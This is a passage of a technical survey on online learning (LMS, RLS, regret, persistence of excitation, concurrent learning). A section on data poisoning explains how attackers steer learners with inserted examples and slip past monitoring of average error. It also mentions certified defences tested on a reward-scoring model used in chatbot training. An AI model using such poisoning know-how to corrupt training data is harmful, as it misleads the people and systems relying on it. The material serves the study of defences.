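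*H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, by the same three researchers, argues that no learner can do better. Suppose an opponent chooses each disturbance so that the target equals what the learner's starting weights predict. The observed error is then zero. A learner that changed its predictions anyway would also change them when its starting weights were correct and there was no disturbance, which would make its energy gain infinite. A learner with a finite energy gain must therefore keep its predictions the same, so every clean error is as large as the disturbance. For example, let the correct weight be 1, the starting weight 0, the feature always 1 and the disturbance v always −1. The target is then always 0, and the clean error is always 1. With μ = 0.5, the ratio of energies after 100 examples is 100/(2 + 100), about 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

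Recursive least squares (RLS) has a larger gain than LMS. With one feature that is always 1 and almost no weight on the starting value, RLS computes a running average. Suppose the correct weight is 0 and the disturbance is 1 for the first 100 examples and 0 afterwards, for a total energy of 100. The clean errors of the running average have a total energy of about 199.5, because the average returns to 0 very slowly after the disturbance ends. For LMS with μ = 0.9 the total is 99.8. Hassibi and colleagues computed the worst disturbance for RLS in a similar case, where the feature is +1 or −1 at random. Under that disturbance, the error of LMS went to zero and the error of RLS did not.

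This protection makes LMS less accurate when the disturbances are harmless. If v is +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the clean errors of LMS with μ = 0.9 have about 82% of the disturbances' energy in the long run, while those of the running average shrink towards zero. Hassibi and colleagues themselves call H∞ estimators over-conservative. The criterion also gives little guidance on the step size, since every μ below the limit attains the value 1. A smaller μ only increases the allowance for the starting weights.

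They proved a local version for neural networks. If the starting weights are close enough to the right ones, the disturbances are small enough, and the data are varied enough, backpropagation also has an energy gain close to 1.

### Regret

The energy bound compares the learner with a set of "best weights", but the proof works for any weight vector u. With v defined as y − uᵀφ and V as ‖u − θ‖², the same algebra holds even if there is no true relation between features and targets.

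A second kind of guarantee bounds the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights chosen with hindsight. With squared loss, regret is Σe² − Σv², where e is the learner's error and v is the error of those best weights. The energy bound applies to Σ(e − v)² instead. *A Last-Step Regression Algorithm for Non-Stationary Online Learning* (2013) notes that filtering theory compares the learner's predictions with those of a reference, while online learning compares both with the actual outcomes.

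The regret proof starts from the exact change in V. Suppose no feature vector is longer than X, and write β = μX², with β below 1. Then

V − V⁺ ≥ μ((2 − β)e² − 2ev).

Since 2ev is at most (1 − β)e² + v²/(1 − β), the right-hand side is at least μ(e² − v²/(1 − β)). Adding up gives

Σe² ≤ V(0)/μ + Σv²/(1 − β).

A small step makes the first term large, and a large step inflates the second. Suppose the learner starts at zero, the comparison weights have length at most W, and their total loss is at most E. The best choice is β = WX/(√E + WX), which gives

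Σe² ≤ (√E + WX)² = E + 2WX√E + (WX)².

Cesa-Bianchi, Long and Warmuth (1993), in *Worst-case Quadratic Loss Bounds for On-line Prediction of Linear Functions* (journal version 1996), proved this bound for the same update and step size. Their regret bound of 2WX√E + (WX)² holds even if the true loss of the best weights is below E. They measure progress by the squared distance to a comparison vector, which is the same as V. They also proved that the bound cannot be improved, and a single example shows why. If the learner predicts zero or less, the opponent sets the target to WX + √E, and otherwise to −(WX + √E). The learner loses at least (√E + WX)², while some weight vector of length W loses only E.

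The bound is useful on long streams. Let W = 2 and X = 1, and suppose the best weights are wrong by 0.1 on every example. Over 10,000 examples, their loss is 100 and the learner's is at most 144. Over a million examples, their loss is 10,000 and the learner's is at most 10,404, so the most extra loss per example falls from 0.0044 to 0.0004. The best step size also falls, from 0.17 to 0.02.

This tuning requires knowing E in advance. If the designer knows only X, the step μ = 2/(3X²) still guarantees a total loss of at most 2.25(X²‖u‖² + Σv²) for every comparison vector u. Alternatively, the designer can shrink the steps like 1/√t and project the weights back into a ball. *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) reviews standard results showing that the regret then grows no faster than √T. The proof in *Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss* (2022) uses the ball to keep V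 bounded, because the sum contains V divided by the current step size. This term grows as the steps shrink, even if V stays the same.

RLS has a worse energy gain than LMS but can have much lower regret. Pai and Zheng (2026) quote the classical bound in *Online Nonstochastic Prediction*. For one feature and a penalty of 1 on the squared weight, the regret is at most ‖u‖² plus the largest squared prediction error times log(1 + Σφ²). In the example with a million data points and the feature always 1, this bound is about 65, against 404 for LMS.

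However, the bound depends on the learner's own largest error. If a system's outputs can grow without limit, so can that error, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Pai and Zheng solve this by giving the learner a rough guess of each value before it predicts. The regret then depends on the largest error of the guess, and for some systems the value from two steps earlier is a good enough guess. They prefer regret to the H∞ criterion because a fixed worst-case predictor can be far from the best one for the disturbances that actually occur.

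### Low regret and large errors

A regret bound limits the learner's total excess loss, so it permits occasional large errors. Calliess (2019), in *Online Optimisation for Online Learning and Control*, gives a sequence of losses that equals 1 when t is 2, 4, 8, 16 or any higher power of 2, and 1/t² at all other steps. Over the first million steps the total loss is about 20, an average of 0.00002. If some fixed weights predict perfectly, a learner with these losses has a regret of about 20 over those steps, yet its loss keeps returning to 1. Calliess proves that when the average loss tends to zero, the loss stays below any given level for longer and longer stretches. This is weaker than ultimate boundedness, which requires the error to eventually stay within a fixed bound. The difference may not matter for a recommender system, but a single large error can crash an aircraft.

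(LMS itself cannot produce exactly this sequence when fixed weights fit every example, since the basic proof caps the sum of its squared errors. But Calliess's result covers any algorithm whose average regret vanishes.)

A learner can also have zero regret because the best fixed weight predicts poorly. Suppose the feature is always 1 and the target is 1 for the first half of the stream and −1 for the second. The best fixed weight is 0, which is wrong by 1 on every example, so a learner that stays at 0 has zero regret. LMS with μ = 0.2 adapts after the switch, and its total squared error would be only about 14, however long the stream. Regret against a comparator that changes over time is a stricter test and belongs in the discussion of drift.

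When successive examples depend on each other, an online learner can have low regret and still end with poor weights. For example, suppose the outcomes are coin flips, each appearing twice in a row, and the learner always predicts the last outcome. It is right 75% of the time, while any fixed prediction is right half the time, so its regret is strongly negative. But if its last prediction is frozen and used from then on, that prediction is right only half the time. Agarwal and Duchi (2012), in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, prove that low regret does carry over to future examples if the dependence between examples fades as they get further apart and the algorithm is stable, meaning that its weights change little from one step to the next. LMS with small steps is stable in this sense as long as its errors are bounded.

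Stability proofs, by contrast, bound the weights or the error but do not compare the learner with a baseline. For instance, the σ-modification bound in the previous section was larger than the error of a learner that never updates.

### Attackers who supply part of the data

In data poisoning, an attacker changes or inserts training examples to make the learner behave badly. The energy bound still applies, because any example has some disturbance v = y − θ*ᵀφ. The learner has to keep μ‖φ‖² at most 1, through normalization or a limit on the features. It also has to limit the targets, because a single target of 1,000 could add about a million to the sum of squared disturbances.

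Suppose the learner starts at the correct weights, the data are otherwise noise-free, and the attacker can shift 100 targets by at most 1 each. The squared clean errors then sum to at most 100, so they average at most 0.0001 over a million examples. With μ = 0.1, V never exceeds 10, so no clean error on a feature vector of length 1 exceeds 3.2. If the attacker can instead shift every target by up to C, the total can grow with the length of the stream, but the long-run mean squared clean error is at most C².

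Errors can do harm even when these guarantees hold. Consider a recommender that predicts how far each product's rating lies above the average, with one feature per product and μ = 0.1. A seller with a product of average quality posts 22 fake reviews that rate it 1 point above average. The product's predicted advantage rises to 0.90, and predictions for other products do not change. The clean errors on those reviews have an energy of 9.2, well within the limit of 22. Averaged over a million examples, that energy is about 0.00001 per example, so an operator who monitors the average error would not notice the attack, even though it succeeded.

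The basic proof also shows how an attacker can steer the learner toward target weights θᴬ by inserting examples that θᴬ fits perfectly. To the learner, these look like clean data whose true weights are θᴬ, so ‖θᴬ − θ‖² takes the place of V and falls with every update. If each feature vector points along the remaining gap θᴬ − θ and μ‖φ‖² = 0.1, each example closes 10% of the gap, and 44 examples close 99% of it.

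*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) proves a result of this kind for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The attacker knows the data and the learner's defence, and can insert examples anywhere in the stream. If the learner only rejects inputs above a certain length, the number of examples the attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the precision it wants. A stricter length limit slows the attack but also discards honest examples.

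They found that other defences can be stronger:

- If a trusted person labels the attacker's inputs, the outcome depends on which labelled examples the attacker can produce. An attack is fast if these include short feature vectors pointing towards the target weights. It is impossible if all of them lie in a convex region that contains no point in that direction.
- The slab defence measures how far an example lies from the average of its class, along the line that joins the averages of the two classes, and discards it if the distance is too large. Wang and colleagues concluded that this may be a highly effective defence overall.

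Both this defence and a similar one based on plain distance need a clean initial dataset to compute the class averages. In a more realistic setting, where the attacker can insert examples only at fixed positions, the defences worked well when the two classes were well separated and the data had few dimensions. The attacker could do more damage on harder classification problems.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) was the first systematic study of these attacks. In their setting, the attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and may alter at most K examples, keeping every feature between −1 and 1. The attacker computes how changing each example would affect all later updates, then improves the altered examples by gradient ascent. Trying every choice of K positions is infeasible, so Wang and Chaudhuri compared three shortcuts.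 One repeatedly alters the example with the largest effect, another searches for the best block of K consecutive examples, and the third alters a batch at the start and then further examples at regular intervals.

The experiments covered four datasets and three types of learning-rate schedule. Attacks that exploited the order of the data did significantly more damage than those that ignored it. Learners whose step size shrank rapidly were more vulnerable, and so were learners judged only on their final weights. One possible reason is that rapidly shrinking steps give early examples more influence. If a learner with one weight and a feature of 1 uses the steps 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, its first three examples determine 59% of its final weight, however long the stream is, so an attacker who controls those three does not need to control any others. A constant step size lets honest data reduce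 the effect of earlier corrupted data, but it also leaves the learner vulnerable to new corrupted data at any time.

Real attackers rarely know which examples will come next in the stream. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who knows neither the future examples nor the distribution that produces them. It treats the attack as a control problem, in which the learner's weights are the state and the altered examples are the control input. In the paper's experiments, the attack performed nearly as well as the best possible one.

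### Certificates found by computer

A certificate is a proof that no attack strategy within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage, whereas a failed attack shows only that one strategy fails. The energy bound is a certificate that a person can derive by hand. Because the proofs reduce to conditions on matrices, a computer can search for better certificates.

The LMS step shows how this works. Let p = e − v be the clean error and s = μ‖φ‖². The exact change in V is μ(s(p + v)² − 2p(p + v)). We want the smallest number g for which this is at most μ(gv² − p²), since g then bounds the energy gain. Rearranging gives the condition

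(1 − s)p² + 2(1 − s)pv + (g − s)v² ≥ 0 for all p and v.

This is a quadratic expression in p and v with the matrix

[ 1 − s  1 − s ]
[ 1 − s  g − s ].

It is never negative exactly when the diagonal entries and the determinant are non-negative, in which case the matrix is called positive semidefinite. If s is below 1, this requires g ≥ 1, and 1 is again the value for LMS. An optimization problem with conditions of this type is called a semidefinite program. It is convex, so standard software can find the best solution even when the matrices are large.

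With a larger step, s = 1.5 on every example, no g works if the full decrease of p² is required. If the required decrease can also be adjusted, the best ratio the program can prove is 9, which is the true value. For example, with one weight, a feature of 1 and μ = 1.5, a disturbance that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 produces clean errors that settle at a magnitude of 0.3, so they have nine times the disturbance's energy. This learner converges without disturbances, since 1.5 is below the limit of 2, but it amplifies an attack like this one.

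For a learner with several weights, the program can also search over the shape of V by replacing ‖θ̃‖² with θ̃ᵀPθ̃ for an unknown matrix P. If it finds no solution, no certificate of this form exists, but the learner may still be stable.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, used such programs to certify learners against an attacker who watches the weights and adapts. Each example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, such as 5%, and is otherwise an honest random draw. The attacker must choose from a limited set of examples, but may use any strategy within it. The certificate requires a function V and a number c such that, for every weight vector and every permitted poisoned example,

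(average of V after the update) − V + loss ≤ c.

When we sum this over the stream, the V terms cancel as before, so the long-run average loss is at most c. V may rise on some steps, as long as the loss on those steps is small enough.

The simplest case is a learner that estimates an average with step 0.1. Suppose the true mean is 0, honest values have variance 1, and the attacker supplies 5% of the values, each at most 3 away from the mean. Take V = 6.6θ², where θ is the current estimate. If θ is positive, the attacker does the most harm by supplying 3, and the left-hand side of the condition becomes −0.254θ² + 0.1782θ + 0.0924. This is at most 0.124, and by symmetry the same bound holds for negative θ.

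| Situation | Long-run mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.053 |
| The attacker always sends 3 | 0.095 |
| The attacker sends 3 or −3, whichever pushes the estimate further from 0 | about 0.11 |
| Certificate with V = 6.6θ² | at most 0.124 |
| Energy bound | at most 1.4 |

The adaptive attack does more damage than the fixed one, and the certificate is within about 10% of the damage from the adaptive attack. The energy bound is more than ten times larger because it treats the honest randomness as if an opponent had chosen it. To get the tighter certificate, the designer has to know the distribution of the honest data and the share of the data that the attacker controls.

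Bose and colleagues let the program choose V among quadratic functions of the weights. They then used the certificates to tune the learner, picking settings that gave both a low loss on honest data and a low certified loss. Since the distribution of honest data is usually unknown beforehand, they tuned on related problems. For example, they tuned a classifier for telling handwritten ones from sevens on other pairs of digits.

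For classification, the defence is a penalty on large weights, which amounts to the leakage of the σ-modification. The experiments covered three image datasets and a linear model that scores the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers, the kind developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. In the image tests, the attacker controlled between 1% and 5% of the data, and the loss under three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified limit. A valid certificate guarantees this, but a stronger attack might bring the loss closer to the limit. The experiments also showed that poorly chosen settings can leave a learner vulnerable, and that the certificates can be used to identify such settings in advance.

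The defence for estimating averages is harder to accept. It adds random noise to every update, and Bose and colleagues report that it clearly reduced the error in problems with 20 dimensions. But an attacker who sees every update can work out how much noise the learner has added so far and send the same poisoned values it would have sent without the noise. The estimate is then the undefended one plus independent noise, which can only increase the mean squared error. The defence therefore cannot help against the strongest attacker, and the reported improvement probably means that the simulated attacker was not the strongest.

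The certificates cover linear models and the long-run average loss, so, like regret, they can miss rare large errors. For deep networks, the condition has to hold over a vast space of weights, and no convex program of this kind is available. Bose and colleagues suggest using AI to search for suitable Lyapunov functions, since neural networks have already found them for some dynamical systems.

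## When the weights converge too: the role of varied data

We can infer little about the weights from bounds on prediction errors and regret. In the earlier example where every feature vector was (1, 1), the weight error settled at (1, −1). Its two components cancelled in every prediction until an input with features (1, −1) arrived.

Gaudio and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with three weights. The predictions became accurate even when the features only jumped between constant values, but the weights converged to their true values only when the features kept varying.

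Wrong weights do no harm while new inputs resemble old ones, but they stop a learner from carrying over what it has learned. Chowdhary (2010) observed in *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation* that traditional adaptive controllers often improve little even when they follow the same command repeatedly, because their weights never settle at the right values.

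### Persistence of excitation

The condition that rules out such cases is persistence of excitation. It requires positive constants a and b and a fixed window length N such that, in every window of N consecutive steps,

aI ≤ Σφφᵀ ≤ bI,

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality between matrices means that, for every vector u of length 1, the sum of (uᵀφ)² over the window lies between a and b. If the weights were wrong by exactly u, then uᵀφ would be the prediction error. So a weight error of length 1, in any direction, must cause squared prediction errors that add up to at least a in every window. The upper limit b only keeps the features from becoming too large.

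If φ is always (1, 1), it has no component along (1, −1), so no positive a exists. The condition can also fail when the features cover every direction infinitely often. Suppose φ is (0, 1) at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and (1, 0) at all other steps. The gaps between the steps with (0, 1) eventually exceed any fixed N, so the condition fails.

For a neural network with many equivalent weight settings, even varied data cannot single out one of them. The results below mostly concern models that are linear in their parameters.

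### How V shrinks in every window

If μ‖φ‖² ≤ 1, each noise-free update lowers V = ‖θ̃‖² by at least μe², so V can stall only if the prediction errors are small. Small errors mean small updates, so the weights hardly move during a window of N examples, and the errors are close to those the initial θ̃ would give on the same examples. Persistence of excitation prevents these from all being small.

To make this exact, number the steps in a window from 1 to N and let θ̃₀ be the parameter error at the start. Undoing the updates made before step i gives

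φᵢᵀθ̃₀ = eᵢ + μ Σ (φᵢᵀφⱼ)eⱼ, summed over j < i.

No factor μφᵢᵀφⱼ exceeds 1 in size, so |φᵢᵀθ̃₀| is at most |e₁| + … + |eᵢ|. Let S be the sum of all the squared errors in the window. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (φᵢᵀθ̃₀)² is at most i·S. Adding over the window gives aV₀ ≤ S·N(N+1)/2, and since V falls by at least μS,

V after the window ≤ (1 − 2μa/(N(N+1))) · V before the window.

The factor is the same for every window, whenever it starts, so the parameter error converges to zero exponentially.

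With μ = 0.5, an update on (1, 0) halves the first weight's error, and an update on (0, 1) halves the second's. The table compares a stream in which the two inputs alternate with one in which (0, 1) appears only every hundredth step. Both streams in the table start from θ̃ = (1, 1), and errors below 10⁻¹⁵ appear as 0.

| Steps | θ̃ when the inputs alternate | θ̃ when (0, 1) comes once in 100 steps |
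|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.03, 0.03) | (0.001, 1) |
| 100 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| 700 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.008) |
| 1,000 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.001) |

In the second stream, the error stays below 0.001 from the 11th prediction to the 99th, but the 100th is off by 1. With μ = 1, the learner would correct the second weight the first time an input involved it, but no step size could correct it earlier.

The general bound is very loose here. For the alternating stream, N = 2 and a = 1, so the bound guarantees that V falls by at least a sixth per window, while V actually falls by three quarters. For the other stream, it guarantees a fall of about 0.01% per 100 steps, while V actually falls by at least three quarters.

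### Why exponential convergence resists disturbances

With a disturbance v in the target, an LMS update changes the parameter error to

θ̃⁺ = θ̃ − μφ(φᵀθ̃) − μφv.

This rule is linear in θ̃ and v, so the effects of the disturbances add, and each fades as fast as an initial error would. If they fade exponentially, their total stays bounded, as it did for the learner with one weight. For the alternating inputs with μ = 0.5 and |v| ≤ 0.1, the error of each weight ends up no larger than about 0.1.

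In the earlier example with the turning feature vector, the same disturbance drove the weights a distance of 100 from their correct values. The feature vector turned by ever smaller angles, so the features in any window of fixed length became nearly parallel, and the data were not persistently exciting.

Under weak excitation the error stays bounded, but the bound can be large. Suppose the features alternate between (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), with a disturbance of +0.1 on the first and −0.1 on the second. Weights that are wrong by (1.9, −2) fit both corrupted targets exactly, and the learner converges to them. The parameter error is then about 28 times the disturbance. The smallest eigenvalue of Σφφᵀ over two steps, which is the largest possible a, is about 0.0026.

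Convergence without a uniform rate does not give this protection. In the textbook example where a weight grows forever, the feature is φ = (1+t)^(−1/2). Without the disturbance, the weight error would be θ̃(0)/(1+t), which tends to zero, but halving it takes one unit of time at the start and 10,000 units from time 9,999. Because the correction keeps slowing, a disturbance that tends to zero can still push the weight to infinity.

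Le and Teel (2022), in *Concurrent learning in high-order tuners for parameter identification*, recall that persistence of excitation is necessary and sufficient for the gradient flow to converge uniformly over starting times. They also recall that uniform convergence gives robustness to bounded disturbances. They prove that persistence of excitation is also sufficient for uniform convergence of the accelerated algorithm of Gaudio and colleagues, which keeps two weight vectors. The usual V can stop decreasing while the weights are still wrong, so their proof pairs it with a second function, built from an integral over future features, whose derivative is negative at those points. Unlike the earlier proof that the prediction error vanishes, theirs does not require the features to change smoothly.

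### Why the condition is hard to secure

Persistence of excitation is a condition on every time window, including future ones, so nobody can tell whether a signal will satisfy it without knowing the signal's future, as Chowdhary and Johnson (2011) point out in *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning*. An aircraft's commands, for example, depend on events in flight, so the designer does not know them beforehand. The designer could add extra variation to the commands, but this uses energy and may interfere with the aircraft's task.

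When the learner's actions shape the data, successful control can remove variety from the data. A controller that brings a machine to rest also brings the features to a constant value, often zero. Data that keep changing can also be uninformative. Suppose a machine follows y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t), with a = 0.5 and b = 1, and the controller always sets u = −0.3y. The feature vector (y, u) is then always a multiple of (1, −0.3), however much y moves. Every pair with a − 0.3b = 0.2 predicts equally well, including a = 0.2 and b = 0, which would mean the control has no effect. The learner can find the true pair only if something other than this fixed rule influences u.

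### Random data and conditional excitation

Random data usually fail the condition too, although they are often varied enough in practice. Suppose a fair coin decides at each step whether the features are (1, 0) or (0, 1). A window of ten steps misses one of the two with probability 1/512, so about 200 of the 100,000 non-overlapping windows in a million steps will miss one. Longer windows make this rarer but never impossible. Gaussian features also violate the upper limit b, since they can be arbitrarily large.

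Lei Guo's conditional excitation, introduced in 1990, replaces the guarantee for every window with an average. Jin and colleagues state it for windows of h steps:

E[ Σ φφᵀ/(δ + ‖φ‖²) | the past ] ≥ αI,

where E is the average over what may happen in the window, given everything that happened before it, and α is a positive constant. The division by δ + ‖φ‖² removes the need for an upper limit on the features.

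θ̃ is already fixed at the start of each step, so for windows of a single step, averaging the formula for the normalized update shows that V falls on average by at least the fraction μ(2 − μ)α. For the coin flips, α is about 1/2, and with μ = 0.5 the average of V falls by 37.5% per step. The result also allows successive examples to depend on each other. If each input repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, then α is about 0.1 and the average of V still falls by 7.5% per step.

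Jin and colleagues, who use the condition for momentum LMS, say it is also necessary for the stability of tracking algorithms under certain circumstances and can hold for systems with feedback. It does not hold for the controller that always sets u = −0.3y, because the features then lie on one line in every possible future.

### Good predictions without excitation

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Online Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems without the I.I.D. Condition*, distinguish the conditions a learner needs to predict from those it needs to find the true weights. Their learner uses data from a single run of a system whose next state is a nonlinear function of the current state, the input and unknown parameters, plus random noise. The input comes from a fixed control policy plus an exploration signal.

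The algorithm is a nonlinear variant of recursive least squares (RLS). The gradient of the predicted state replaces φ, a step size scales each update, and a projection keeps the weights in a ball known to contain the true ones. The Lyapunov function is again V = θ̃ᵀRθ̃, where the matrix R accumulates information about the directions covered so far. Noise can now raise V, but Zhang and Zhang prove that V plus a weighted sum of the squared clean errors (the parts of the prediction errors due to wrong weights) grows at most logarithmically.

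Ordinary RLS with a single feature that always equals 1 shows where the logarithm comes from. The learner computes a running average, so if the noise has variance 1, the expected squared clean error after t examples is 1/t. The sum of these errors grows like the logarithm of the number of examples and is only about 14 after a million.

The bound limits both the regret and the error in the weights, θ̃. Zhang and Zhang use "regret" for the sum of the squared clean errors. The average regret per step tends to zero whether or not the data are varied, and if the outputs stay bounded, the total after T steps grows at most like log T. The weight error is limited because V is at least λ‖θ̃‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of R and measures how much information the learner has about the least covered direction. Therefore ‖θ̃‖² is at most of order log T/λ, and the weights converge whenever λ grows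 faster than log T.

This condition is much weaker than persistence of excitation, which makes λ grow in proportion to T. In the stream where (0, 1) appears only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it has appeared 1,000 times after a million steps, while the logarithm of a million is about 14. The weights of ordinary RLS converge even though the gaps between appearances of (0, 1) grow without limit.

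The weaker condition also lets a controller explore less over time. Zhang and Zhang give an example with exploration of size t^(−1/4)√(log t), which is about 0.30 at step 10,000 and 0.12 at step one million. The squared parameter error still shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1/√t. Constant exploration would give a faster rate, log t/t, but the disturbance to the system would never shrink.

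In simulations of a system with two states and one input, the average regret tended to zero without exploration, but the parameter error did not. Without exploration, the input was a fixed combination of the two states, so the data could not separate its effect from theirs. With constant or decaying exploration, both quantities tended to zero.

The theorems assume that the controlled system is already stable, meaning that without noise its state shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The simulated system does not strictly satisfy this, because its S-shaped function equals 0.5 at zero, which moves a state of zero away from zero. The result still holds here because the proof uses the assumption only to limit the average size of the outputs, and the function never exceeds 1.

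### Concurrent learning

A learner can also keep a few informative examples and replay them. Chowdhary and Johnson developed this method, concurrent learning, for adaptive control. For ordinary prediction, the update in discrete time is

θ⁺ = θ + μ(φe + Σφⱼeⱼ), with eⱼ = yⱼ − θᵀφⱼ,

where the sum runs over the stored examples and the learner recomputes each eⱼ with its current weights. Without noise, eⱼ = θ̃ᵀφⱼ, so the update multiplies θ̃ by I − μM, where M = φφᵀ + Σφⱼφⱼᵀ. Take V = ‖θ̃‖² as before. If μ is small enough that no eigenvalue of μM exceeds 1, then

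V⁺ ≤ (1 − μλ)V,

where λ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the stored sum Σφⱼφⱼᵀ. It is positive exactly when the stored feature vectors span all directions, which takes at least as many examples as there are weights. From then on V shrinks at every step, even if every new input is the same. A finite stretch of varied data is enough, and the learner can check the condition by computing λ.

In the stream where (0, 1) appears once in 100 steps, suppose the learner stores one example of each input. After step 100 it replays (0, 1) at every step, so the second weight's error falls from 0.5 to below 0.01 in six more steps instead of 600. If every input is (1, 1), replay does not help because the store contains only one direction.

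In control, replay strengthens the proof for systems like the oven, where V = ½e² + ½‖θ̃‖². Without replay, dV/dt = −ke², which is zero whenever e is zero, even if the weights are wrong. Replay adds the term −θ̃ᵀ(Σφⱼφⱼᵀ)θ̃. If the stored data are varied enough, dV/dt is then negative unless e and θ̃ are both zero, and both converge to zero exponentially.

Replay then needs the value of θ*ᵀφⱼ at the moment of storage, which for the oven is dx/dt + kx. Few sensors measure dx/dt directly, and estimating it amplifies noise. Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2015) used integrals of the measurements instead of the derivative. In their simulations, this was more robust to noise than the method that used derivatives. Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues (2017), in *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators*, still estimated the derivative but added a rule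 to discard examples stored while the estimate was poor.

Noise in the stored targets does not average out, because the learner replays the same noise each time. The stored data also takes up memory. A model with 1,000 weights needs at least 1,000 stored feature vectors, or a million numbers, which is as many as the RLS matrix holds.

The rate of convergence depends on which examples the learner keeps. Chowdhary and Johnson tested this on a simulation of wing rock, a rolling oscillation of agile aircraft that can grow until it damages the structure. The model had six unknown weights. With the standard update, the weights stopped changing at wrong values once the aircraft was level. With replay they kept improving after that point. The researchers compared three ways of filling a limited store, and measured the coverage of the least covered direction by the smallest singular value of the stored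 data:

| Rule for a full store | Smallest singular value after 40 seconds | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing examples | 0.027 | still approaching the true values |
| Replace the oldest example | 0.098 | closer, but not there |
| Replace an example only if that raises the smallest singular value | 0.352 | correct within 20 seconds |

Sarsılmaz (2016), in *Comparison of Concurrent Learning and Derivative-Free Model Reference Adaptive Control*, found a gap in the original proofs for stores whose contents change. The value of λ must stay above a fixed positive limit, because it could otherwise shrink towards zero while remaining positive at every moment. The third rule in the table keeps λ above such a limit.

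### When stored data go stale

Replay assumes that old examples still describe the relation to be learned. Suppose a learner has one weight, a feature that is always 1, and ten stored examples with the target 0. If the target jumps to 1, the new examples pull the weight towards 1 while the ten old ones pull it towards 0. The weight settles at 1/11, so the prediction error stays at about 0.91 while the old examples remain in the store, whereas plain LMS would drive the error to zero.

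Discarding old examples solves this but can lose directions that the recent data do not cover. By contrast, the rule that maximizes the smallest singular value depends only on the features, so an out-of-date target never causes it to replace an example. Chowdhary and Johnson left for future work the problem of checking whether stored data are still relevant. A later paper, *Exponential parameter and tracking error convergence guarantees for adaptive controllers*, gives an algorithm that both records and forgets data.

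De La Torre, Chowdhary and Johnson (2013) showed in *Concurrent learning adaptive control for linear switched systems* that after a system switches abruptly between modes, the stored data eventually satisfy the independence condition again, without extra excitation from the commands.

If the true weights change continuously, the learner replays data generated by earlier weights. Sarsılmaz proved that the errors are then uniformly ultimately bounded, provided that the true weights and their rates of change are bounded. In simulations, performance depended heavily on the problem and the rule for storing data. In Sarsılmaz's simulation of wing rock with a changing angle of attack, large uncertainty and random disturbances, concurrent learning did worse than a controller that used delayed copies of its own weights to cancel the unknown forces, without trying to learn the true weights.

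## Tracking a changing target

The basic proof for LMS assumed that the best weights θ* stay in place. In many streams they move, for instance when customers change their tastes or when an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. Suppose that θ* moves by a vector Δ after each update. The learner does not observe this movement, and the parameter error becomes

θ̃⁺ = θ̃ − μφe + Δ.

Let a be the parameter error after the update but before the target moves, so that θ̃⁺ = a + Δ. The movement then changes V = ‖θ̃‖² by

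‖a + Δ‖² − ‖a‖² = 2aᵀΔ + ‖Δ‖².

The term 2aᵀΔ is positive whenever the target moves further away from the learner, and it grows with the parameter error. A movement of length 0.01 can add 0.02 to V when the error has length 1, but it can add 2 when the error has length 100. A proof therefore needs some other way to keep the parameter error bounded, and the literature contains two.

One condition for bounding the parameter error is persistence of excitation. In the earlier example, where the features alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and μ = 0.5, the parameter error halves every two steps. A target that moves by at most ν per step adds at most 2ν over those two steps, so the error after each pair of steps is eventually at most about 4ν. Without persistent excitation, this bound no longer holds. If the features are always (1, 0) and the second component of the best weight vector moves by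 0.01 per step in the same direction, the parameter error reaches 100 after 10,000 steps, although the predictions remain accurate.

The other way is projection. If θ* and the learner's weights both stay in a known convex set of diameter D, then a and a + Δ are at most D long, and the movement raises V by at most 2D‖Δ‖. Adding this to the one-step inequality behind the energy bound gives, for μ‖φ‖² ≤ 1,

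Σ(e − v)² ≤ V(0)/μ + Σv² + (2D/μ)Σ‖Δ‖.

This bound holds without excitation, but it limits only the total squared clean error e − v. Here Δ contains only the movement of the best weights, unlike the drift term in the LS-OGD proof.

### Noise against lag

For the learner with one weight and a feature that is always 1, we can calculate the long-run error exactly. Its parameter error follows

θ̃⁺ = (1 − μ)θ̃ − μv + Δ.

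Suppose that the noise v has mean zero and standard deviation σ, that the movement Δ has mean zero and standard deviation ν, and that all of them are independent. If we square both sides and average, the cross terms vanish. Once the mean squared parameter error M has settled, it satisfies M = (1 − μ)²M + μ²σ² + ν², and therefore

M = (μ²σ² + ν²)/(μ(2 − μ)).

The table uses σ = 1 and ν = 0.1. In the last column, the target rises by exactly 0.1 every step instead of moving randomly.

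| Step size μ | Part of M from noise | Part of M from drift | M | M if the target always rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.51 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.020 | 0.196 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.347 | 0.37 |

A larger step reduces the lag behind the target but averages out less of the noise. For small μ, M is roughly μσ²/2 + ν²/(2μ), which is smallest when the two terms are equal, at μ = ν/σ. For the values in the table, the exact minimum is at μ ≈ 0.095. If the drift is much larger than the noise, the best step approaches 1, because the latest example is then more informative than all the earlier ones together.

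The best constant step is the one the Kalman filter settles at for this problem. Pai and Zheng recall that this filter is optimal when the noise is Gaussian and its statistics are known. So when both the noise and the target's movements are Gaussian, no learner can achieve a mean squared error below about 0.105 here.

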